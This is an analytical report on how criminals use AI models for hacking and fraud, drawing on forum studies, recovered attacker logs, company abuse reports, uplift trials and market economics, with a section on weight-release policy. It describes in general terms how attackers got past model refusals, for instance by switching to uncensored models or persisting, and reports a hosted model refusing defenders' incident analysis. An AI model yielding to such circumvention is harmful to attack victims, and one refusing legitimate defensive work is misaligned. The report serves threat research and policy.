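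| Evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open forums | What many low-level offenders try, buy and complain about | Closed groups, and people who succeed and keep quiet |
| Prompt logs from attackers' machines | What someone asked for and what the model did | Careful attackers, and people who soon gave up |
| AI companies' abuse reports | Activity across a platform, including refusals | Misuse the company did not recognise, and most use of other models |
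| Incident investigations | Real damage to real victims | Whether the attacker used AI, unless traces survive |
| Vendors' counts of mentions | How much people discuss and advertise AI | Whether anyone used it |

### The Cambridge forum study

Hughes and colleagues carried out the largest study of forums. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They found 808,526 threads with at least one matching post, then removed those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

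Far fewer than 97,895 threads were about using AI for crime. The search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single match was enough to include a long thread. The researchers used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to sort the threads, and it linked only 2,603 (2.7 per cent) to AI coding. About a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant. The model was nearly always wrong about finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, so the researchers did not use those results.

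Most of their conclusions come from reading forum discussions. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads: 2,603 picked by the model, 300 chosen at random across forums and dates, and 300 chosen at random from groups of threads on similar topics. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the researchers had asked the model to find long discussions of vibe coding, so its selection consisted mostly of those and missed other uses of AI that were much more common.

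Experienced programmers gained the most. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes when they used AI to write short scripts and explain error messages. Beginners often lacked those skills, and the researchers found no significant evidence that criminal chatbots helped them learn or build working tools. When one user explained how he had disguised malware with DeepSeek's help, another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job easy. The researchers also found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw.

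Criminals and hustlers whose businesses already depended on high volume were the first to adopt AI. Some filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money or sold AI-written e-books, often making only a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used AI to talk to more people at once, clone voices and get fake accounts past identity checks. Cheap content helps these businesses more than it helps hackers because they earn little from each page or message. But AI also reduced some of their income. Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from spam sites, and some fraudsters thought potential victims were turning to chatbots for romance instead.

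### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The additional 77,395 threads average about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of this increase may come from older threads in which someone has since mentioned AI.

From January, large numbers of forum users began using Claude for coding, as programmers in ordinary companies were doing. They mostly used it for routine software that any business might need. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. More people announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them. Prices for programming work fell, and some fraudsters mentioned supplementing their income with low-paid manual jobs. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a gold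 rush. A programmer who works twice as fast gains little if his competitors do too, since customers can then demand lower prices.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers analysed only 575 threads from the extended collection, and a model had selected 548 of them for their connection with AI coding. AI coding would therefore look common in this sample even if it were not common overall. However, the number of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, and that count did not depend on the model's selection.

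Anyone can join the forums in this study, so it provides little evidence about closed groups. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) used data from Flare, a security company that also monitors invitation-only forums. They searched for discussions of AI and its malicious uses and found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After checking a summary of each, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people, an average of 1.4 each, so most people made a passing remark rather than describing long experience with AI.

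Dupont and colleagues found growing curiosity about AI among criminals, but also doubts about whether it worked and worries about how it would affect their businesses and security. Hughes and colleagues interpret the study as showing that most people were trying to use mainstream tools and very few succeeded with products made for criminals. This suggests that scepticism in 2025 extended beyond beginners, but the study ended before AI coding took off.

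### Logs from attackers' machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep logs of users' requests on the users' own computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyses logs that Cisco Talos collected after attackers accidentally exposed them online. The attackers used AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for security flaws, in some cases to earn the legal rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

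Logs record what people did rather than what they chose to say on forums. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), one French-speaking hacker used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers and stole passwords and program code from 54 of them. Talos thinks he was a novice or intermediate programmer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls* describes a beginner who used a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

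Talos nevertheless agrees with Hughes and colleagues that skill determines how much people gain from AI. Beginners produced working programs but could not improve them, while experts built what Talos calls "astonishing" capabilities. The two studies differ more on what people at each skill level can achieve. Few of the beginners in the forum study seem to have done anything comparable to hijacking 2,000 televisions. Talos also found skilled attackers using AI to automate the search for zero-days, which nobody had credibly described on the forums.

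A May 2026 report from Google supports Talos on zero-days. It described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. Anyone who can develop such an exploit has good reason not to discuss it on an open forum.

Investigators who respond to a break-in can confirm that it did damage, but they often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. OALABS Research learned how the hacker in Addis Ababa had used AI because the server's owner copied the hacker's files before cleaning the machine. Otherwise, the breaches might have looked like ordinary hacking.

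### What AI companies report

AI companies can monitor every request on their own platforms, but they publish only part of what they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved, so its size does not show how many criminals used Claude or even how many accounts Anthropic banned. Of the 832 users, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move through a victim's network.

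Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

They also found that a user's skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences between users. This seems to contradict the forum and log studies, but the score doesn't measure whether a criminal got a good tool or made any money. It includes potential damage, and people who asked for help inside a victim's network tended to score higher. The hacker in Addis Ababa might have scored highly even though there is no sign that he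 earned anything. Claude also graded users' skill from their requests, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), goes further and argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Some of its cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One suspected affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says these cases are not typical misuse, but they do show that small groups can now carry out such attacks.

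OpenAI's reports describe more ordinary fraud. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian network that was trying to make its existing work faster and more accurate. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests into ChatGPT by hand, while an automated chatbot also talked to victims. OpenAI considers this mixture unusual. That fits the accounts of scam-compound insiders, none of whom had seen AI take over the long stage of building trust.

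OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and someone asking whether a message is a scam is much easier to recognise than a romance scammer.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. Google investigates break-ins as well as misuse of its own Gemini models, so it can learn about attackers who use other companies' AI. But "industrial-scale" describes a trend and does not measure how many criminals are involved. Intel 471's *2026 Cyber Threat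 Trends & Outlook Report* (2026) is less alarming, concluding that in 2025 AI made criminals more efficient but was not the main force behind crime for profit. Intel 471 sells threat information, so it had little commercial reason to play down the danger.

### Do safeguards slow criminals down?

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users could easily get around models' safeguards at first, but since late 2024 users have complained that ways around them are hard to find and usually stop working within a week. Some turned to offline models, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and less useful. They conclude that safeguards add enough effort and delay to stop many low-level offenders from expanding, even though a determined person can get around them.

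One suggested test of whether safeguards work is the price of criminal AI services. In 2023 one forum seller offered fake nude images of real people for $1 each. Customers will pay for such a service only if making the images themselves is difficult, so a price that fell towards zero could be a sign that safeguards were failing. Researchers would need to allow for competition between sellers, which would also push the price down.

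Talos reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that safeguards "did not provide much protection" and that most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques. One operator who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. The beginner with the televisions met resistance only after the model had built the basic tool, and then spent considerable effort trying to get more help.

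Both studies could be right, because they observed different people. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a crime. Refusals make 700 of them give up, and some of those complain on a forum. The other 300 keep trying and succeed. A researcher reading the forum will find many frustrated people, while one who recovers logs from active operations will find mostly successes. In this example, the safeguards stopped 70 per cent of the people but almost none of the operations in the logs. If the 300 would have caused 95 per cent of the total damage without safeguards, the safeguards prevented only 5 per cent of it.

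The studies also use different standards for whether safeguards work. Talos looked mainly at whether the model eventually complied, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked at whether safeguards made crime slower and harder to expand. Safeguards failed by Talos's standard in the case of the beginner with the televisions, but they may still have slowed him down, since he spent time arguing with the model that he could have spent on attacks.

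The kind of request probably matters too. Many forum users wanted a chatbot that would answer anything, while the people in the Talos logs asked coding tools for help with specific technical tasks. Those tasks can look like legitimate security work. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models have to support people who look for flaws or test companies' defences for a living.

Stricter safeguards can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026 a hosted model refused to analyse evidence from a break-in at Hugging Face, and Cisco Talos warns that such refusals are becoming more common.

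Some evidence suggests that stronger controls work. In the cases Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards against it. Some attackers may not have needed a more capable model, and Anthropic may not have detected every attacker. But at least one Russian-speaking criminal wanted a more capable model and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude.

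AI companies could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how many suspicious users leave after a refusal, how many try again and how many succeed. Even then, they would not know whether the users who left had abandoned the crime or moved to another model.

### What 22 million posts can tell us

The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from the security company Flashpoint gives by far the largest count, more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes between January and June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) describes these more narrowly than Flashpoint does, as posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits.

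The figure of 22 million counts posts, not people or crimes. A seller who puts the same advertisement in 1,000 Telegram channels can add 1,000 to the total, and Flashpoint itself describes a lot of spamming. The number also looks smaller beside the volume of messages such companies collect. Flare gathered more than 240 million Telegram messages in November 2025. At that rate it would gather about 1.44 billion in six months, and 22 million is about 1.5 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, since the two companies monitor different channels.

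Flashpoint used language-analysis software to count the posts, and such totals can shrink a great deal when people check them. Dupont and colleagues kept only 1.3 per cent of the threads their search returned, partly because they excluded some subjects, such as AI-generated pornography. As an example of how far a poorly supported number can spread, they cite a 2025 report from MIT's business school, which claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware applications used AI. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

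Flashpoint also reports that criminals are moving to open-source models that they run on their own machines, and have less need to ask for help in public. If so, private use could be growing while public discussion declines. But Flashpoint says this move hides the activity from outsiders, which makes the claim difficult to check.

A decline in discussion can have other causes. In the Cambridge study, threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then became less common. Hughes and colleagues think this happened because people had learned how to do it and no longer needed advice. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, but probably because users had found them disappointing. Researchers need to know what people did next before they can interpret a decline as a sign of success or failure.

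### Hosted or open-weight?

Nearly all the misuse that researchers have documented in detail involves hosted models, partly because that is where they have looked for it. All 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed were Claude accounts, and Talos searched for logs from tools that mostly use hosted models. Forums, interviews and leaked chats are more useful for comparing hosted and open-weight models, since criminals can mention either kind there.

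| Evidence | Could it reveal both kinds? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' abuse reports | Mostly not | Almost entirely hosted |
| Talos logs | Partly | Mostly hosted, with at least one switch to an uncensored model |
| Cambridge forum study | Yes | Mainly hosted, with offline models as a weaker substitute |
| Interviews with scam-compound insiders | Yes | All 34 people asked about AI had used ChatGPT |
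| Leaked ransomware chats | Yes | ChatGPT at Black Basta, Qwen and DeepSeek at The Gentlemen |
| Flashpoint | Not directly | A move towards local models |

Together, these sources suggest that most criminals who use AI still rely mainly on hosted models, but they do not support an exact percentage. The forum study counted mentions of six product names, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but none was an open-weight model. The scam-compound interviews and leaked chats cover only a few organisations.

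Known cases can be lopsided even when actual use is evenly split. Suppose 1,000 criminals use hosted models and 1,000 use private copies of open-weight ones. If investigators discover one in 20 of the first group but one in 200 of the second, they will find 50 hosted users and five private ones. Hosted models will appear to account for 91 per cent of misuse when the true figure is 50 per cent.

The categories also overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models for different parts of an operation. Criminals may also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. Those customers might tell a researcher that they used Claude. A criminal who mentions DeepSeek could be running a private copy or using the company's servers.

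Most of this evidence is also older than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The account data studied by Guru and colleagues end in March 2026, Flashpoint's count ends in June, and the forum study ends in July.

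## Uplift assessment when attackers trade with one another

Even an exact count of the criminals who use AI would not show how much it helps them, because some would do just as well without it. Researchers measure uplift by testing what a model can do on its own, comparing people who have a model with people who don't, or estimating the model's effect on each part of an attack. These methods mostly treat an attacker as someone who works alone, but real attackers buy from and sell to one another.

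### Tests of the model

A capability test gives a model a task and scores the result. It needs no volunteers, so developers and governments can repeat it for each new model. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 browser flaws. Models earn credit for each stage they complete, from triggering a flaw to running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never completed the final stage.

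A beginner working alone can't use an unfinished exploit, so the extra eight points give him no uplift. But a specialist might buy the exploit and finish it, so the same score can still mean some uplift for a market of attackers.

### Trials with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, a mix of novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated end-to-end attacks. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

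On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences could be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of them had to follow up three or more times, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

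*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no benefit from using models, even though they ran without their safety filters. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five linked tasks over eight weeks. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The researchers had picked models that did well on biology benchmarks, so high scores did not lead to practical help in this trial.

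AI agents had made RAND's result out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and someone to deal with programs that got stuck. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues did not repeat the trial with new volunteers, so they have no new estimate of human uplift. But a novice who can install an agent can now apparently do what hardly anyone in the trial could.

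### Models of a whole attack

Risk models are used to estimate the real damage that such abilities could cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks per attacker in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the probability of success, they divided an attack into steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every one.

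To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers described hacking tasks of increasing difficulty to cybersecurity experts and asked how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could complete them. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They then drew random values from all the estimates to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

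The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the one scenario that both people and Claude assessed, people expected a much larger increase than Claude did, in places more than ten times as large. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because Claude's estimates left out some of the extreme outcomes in the original figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

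They also admit that their scenarios fit specialised criminals poorly. An initial access broker finishes his work when he puts stolen logins up for sale, but much of the harm comes later. The researchers modelled the broker in detail, then made rough assumptions about his customers and counted only those who used the logins for ransomware. They suggest chaining several models, so that one criminal's product becomes another's starting point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out a network of linked probabilities for AI-assisted phishing in which, for example, more convincing messages change the success rate. A similar link could connect a tool's seller to its buyers.

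### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on harder ones.

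After the training, the model's scores on professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. On five small simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too soon, wasting time on slow commands and misusing its tools. Refusals didn't explain the failures, since even the original gpt-oss never refused an exercise. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better set-up or more varied training data might have produced a more dangerous model.

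OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how this work informed the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the company's term for an ability that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI also considered marginal risk by asking whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do. But it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the tests did not show how much more gpt-oss could help criminals than the models they could already download. In the published version of the study (2026), Wallace et al. describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

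The generous budget made this a demanding test of ability, but the test did not cover what an attacker might do with the retrained model afterwards. A business as small as RaccoonO365 could not have afforded such training. A richer group could pay for it once and rent the model to hundreds of customers. The harm would then depend on the number of customers as well as on the model's scores.

OpenAI's conclusion was also specific to the time it was made. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed a later model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the network that the Astra models later solved.

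Open-weight models have also advanced. Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's tests even though Moonshot said it had cut hacking data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, which hackers also need. AISI tested the hosted version, so its results don't show how much more hacking ability a well-funded group could train into the published weights. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this for gpt-oss.

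### A market of novices and experts

Criminal income can be calculated in much the same way as the damage in a risk model:

income = attackers × attempts each × success rate × take per success

The take is what the attacker receives. Victims often lose more than that, because they also pay for repairs and lost work.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 experts make one attempt each, and each success brings in $10,000. Novices succeed 2 per cent of the time and experts 40 per cent. A new model might help every novice a little, or an expert might use it to build a tool that 300 of the novices rent, raising their success rate to 10 per cent.

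| Situation | Successes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 by novices + 8 by experts = 28 | $280,000 |
| Novices use the model themselves and reach 3 per cent | 30 + 8 = 38 | $380,000 |
| An expert packages it for 300 novices | 30 with the tool + 14 without + 8 by experts = 52 | $520,000 |
| The same, after saturation cuts the take by a quarter | 52 | $390,000 |

The last income equals that from 39 successes at the original income per success, although there are 52 victims. Tracking only criminal income would show a rise of 39 per cent, while the number of victims rose by 86 per cent.

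If researchers ran a trial that gave novices a chatbot, they would measure the rise from 2 to 3 per cent and predict ten more victims, whereas the packaged tool adds 24. The trial might well miss even the smaller effect, because it would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, and RAND's study had 157 people altogether. About 140 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 2 to 10 per cent. Researchers could have an expert build a tool with the model, then ask novices to try it on a simulated network.

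Trials of novices also leave out the people most likely to build such tools. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, 958 teams of people and 120 teams with AI agents each attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained much from AI, while less skilled ones did worse. The teams seem to have chosen which group to enter, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. But Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern on criminal forums, where skilled programmers benefited most.

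Resale doesn't always make uplift larger than a trial suggests. If the 300 customers already rented an older kit that gave them an 8 per cent success rate, there would have been 46 successes before the model, and the new tool would add only six. The sceptics' best objection is that criminals have had ready-made kits for years, so a fair test would compare the new tool with the best kit already on sale. Some buyers will also get a product that doesn't work. If 100 of the 300 rented a fake and stayed at 2 per cent, total successes would be 44 instead of 52.

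### When a better hacker earns no more

A capability test can also overstate the uplift criminals would get. Suppose the launderers in this market can handle the proceeds of only 30 successful attacks. The packaged tool still makes its users five times as likely to succeed, but 22 of the 52 successes bring in no money. Paid successes rise from 28 to 30, so income rises by only 7 per cent before any saturation. The hacker in Addis Ababa seems to have had a similar problem.

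Multiplying the four quantities hides this limit, because doubling any one appears to double the total. A better calculation would cap the number of successful attacks at the number criminals can turn into money, as the earlier formula for phishing income does. The 22 unpaid attacks would still harm their victims, so they should count toward harm but not income.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For fraud and extortion, these may include tasks that a hacking benchmark doesn't cover, such as reading stolen documents, persuading a victim to pay or finding an account to receive the money.

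Bottlenecks can also move, so a step that limits attackers' income when a model is released may no longer do so a year later. If stolen money piles up, launderers can charge more, and the higher fees attract new launderers. Chinese-language laundering networks have already expanded rapidly.

### Newcomers, switching and defence

So far the example has had a fixed number of attackers, as a trial does. Suppose the tool costs $300 to rent. A customer with a 10 per cent chance of taking $7,500 can expect $750, or $450 after rent. An unaided novice could originally expect only $200, so outsiders now have a reason to join.

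If newcomers want at least $200 for their trouble, they will keep joining until the take per success falls to $5,000. If each extra success continues to reduce the take by the same amount as before, this happens at 76 successes, after 240 newcomers have rented the tool. Total income is then $380,000, slightly less than before they arrived, but there are 24 more victims. Someone tracking only income would think the problem had stopped growing. The rent doesn't change total income because it only passes stolen money from one criminal to another.

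Some of those newcomers may have given up another crime. If half of the 240 left a fraud in which each had a 5 per cent chance of finding a victim, that fraud would have six fewer victims, and the net increase would be 18 instead of 24. Police operations cause similar switching, as when Tycoon 2FA's customers moved to other kits. Researchers who study only the growing crime will overestimate the net increase.

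Defenders can use the same models. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone ignore this, and they want future tests to include people who detect and resist the intruder. In August 2026, OpenAI began giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the model found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, along with two flaws that Google has since fixed. These counts don't show how many attacks the work will prevent, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws.

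Defenders would have to cut every attacker's success rate by 46 per cent to bring the 52 successes back down to 28. Large companies might manage that, but attackers could then turn to small ones that rarely install updates. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

A trial is also too short to show the effect of reinvestment. In the model described earlier, a group that loses 20 per cent of its capacity each period and reinvests 30 per cent of its profit shrinks by 2 per cent a period if each unit of capacity earns a profit of 0.60. If AI raises that profit to 0.72, the group instead grows by 1.6 per cent a period. Its profit is 20 per cent higher at the start, but after ten periods it is 72 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Saturation would reduce this gap, especially if rivals had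 the same AI model. A small uplift matters more for a group whose reinvestment roughly replaces the capacity it loses.

### Prices as evidence

Prices in criminal markets respond to resale, new entrants and bottlenecks, so they could reveal some of what trials miss. But all three can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Sign | What would suggest uplift | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price of access to a company's network | It falls while sales rise | The access on offer may be worse |
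| Price of phishing kits | The cost per usable login falls | A flat monthly fee can hide new features, and a takedown can push prices up |
| Price of chatbots without safeguards | It falls close to the ordinary price of the same model | Stolen accounts make some services cheap, and other sellers deliver nothing |
| Laundering fees | They rise as thefts increase | Police pressure also raises them |
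| Affiliates' share of ransoms | It falls as skilled attackers become easier to replace | Operators may raise it to attract affiliates from rivals |
| Delay before criminals can rent a new technique | It gets shorter | Researchers know only when they noticed the technique |

Access prices are hard to interpret without the number of sales. If AI makes it easier to break into networks, brokers should sell more access at lower prices. If fewer victims pay ransoms, prices should also fall, but brokers should sell less access. The fall in prices since 2023 could fit either explanation, or reflect the glut of poor access. A better measure would track the price of one kind of access, such as an administrator's login at a company of a given size.

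For chatbots without safeguards, the useful figure is the premium criminals pay over what the same model costs an ordinary customer. They pay it partly to avoid refusals, so a premium close to zero would suggest that refusals cause them little trouble. But they also pay it for anonymity, and many buyers can't tell which model they are getting. AISI's published costs per task for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro provide a legal price for comparison, though someone using a stolen key pays neither that price nor the criminal seller's.

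Leading groups let affiliates keep 80 to 90 per cent of the proceeds, which suggests that experienced affiliates are still scarce. If AI had made capable attackers plentiful, operators should be able to offer less. However, The Gentlemen, which offers the most, may be paying more only to establish itself.

Researchers could also compare prices before and after the release of a capable open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. On marketplaces that also sell drugs, drug prices could serve as a control. A police operation or a fall in the value of Bitcoin would probably affect both trades, whereas a better hacking model should affect only the hacking trade. The comparison would miss private sales, and advertised prices may differ from what buyers pay.

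## What the economics imply for releasing model weights

Comparing prices before and after a release can show whether the release helped criminals, but by then the developer can't take the model back. The developer has to decide before this evidence is available, and has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them secret.

### Six ways to release a model

| Choice | What becomes harder for criminals | For how long | What legitimate users lose |
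|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Publish in stages | Getting a copy without vetting | Until the last stage | People outside the first group have to wait |
| Delay publication | Using the model with no provider watching | Until publication, or until an equal open-weight model appears | Private use and adaptation during the wait |
| Remove dangerous knowledge first | Getting the missing skill | Until somebody restores it or publishes an equal model | Defenders lose the same skill |
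| Offer hosted access only | Avoiding refusals, bans and identification | Until an equal open-weight model appears | Private use, adaptation and a choice of hosts |
| Give defenders early access | Finding victims with unfixed flaws | As long as the fixes last | People outside the programme have to wait |

Z.ai combined several of these for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the company would first share the model with selected partners and publish the weights about two weeks later, after further safety checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Two weeks barely delays criminals, but it gives a developer a last chance to find a reason not to publish. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified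 users, but it could enforce this restriction only on its own service, not on private copies.

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the programme included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Early access can keep helping defenders even after an equally capable open-weight model is released, because the flaws they have fixed stay fixed whatever model an attacker uses.

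Finding a flaw does not fix it, though. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026, and thinks people probably found them with AI. Every user then has to install the fixes, and the small companies that ransomware groups often attack tend to do so slowly.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works only if the model can't easily relearn it or piece it together from other skills. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro did so well in AISI's tests even though Moonshot had removed hacking data. Removal is even less likely to work for fraud, because a useful language model has to be able to write a friendly message. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests publishing the core of a model while keeping its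 most sensitive components under licence, but admits that this would be technically difficult.

### What a delay is worth

The harm that a delay prevents depends on how soon criminals can get the same ability elsewhere:

harm avoided = H × the smaller of (D and G) × (1 − h)

H is the harm per month that criminals would do with the model's new abilities. D is the planned delay in months, G is the number of months until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, and h is the share of criminal demand that hosted accounts already meet.

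Suppose a developer delays releasing a model's weights for 12 months, an equally capable open-weight model appears after five, and hosted accounts already meet 60 per cent of the demand. The delay avoids 5 × 0.4 = 2 months' worth of harm, and the last seven months avoid no more. The 60 per cent is illustrative, but five months is within the range AISI has measured for the lag between closed and open-weight models.

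| Situation | Equal open-weight model appears | Demand met by hosted accounts | Harm avoided by a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight rival is already as good | Already available | 60 per cent | None |
| The model is five months ahead | After 5 months | 60 per cent | 2 months' worth |
| The model is well ahead of all open-weight rivals | After more than 12 months | 60 per cent | 4.8 months' worth |
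| The model is well ahead, and hosted models reliably refuse criminals | After more than 12 months | 10 per cent | 10.8 months' worth |

Delaying release is therefore worth most when a model can do something new and hosted services keep criminals from using that capability. Developers can't be sure in advance that both conditions hold. Withers argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap between closed and open-weight models, but the gap has since narrowed on AISI's hacking tests. Even Mythos Preview's lead may have been smaller than it seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people rated GPT-5.5, another closed model, as equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

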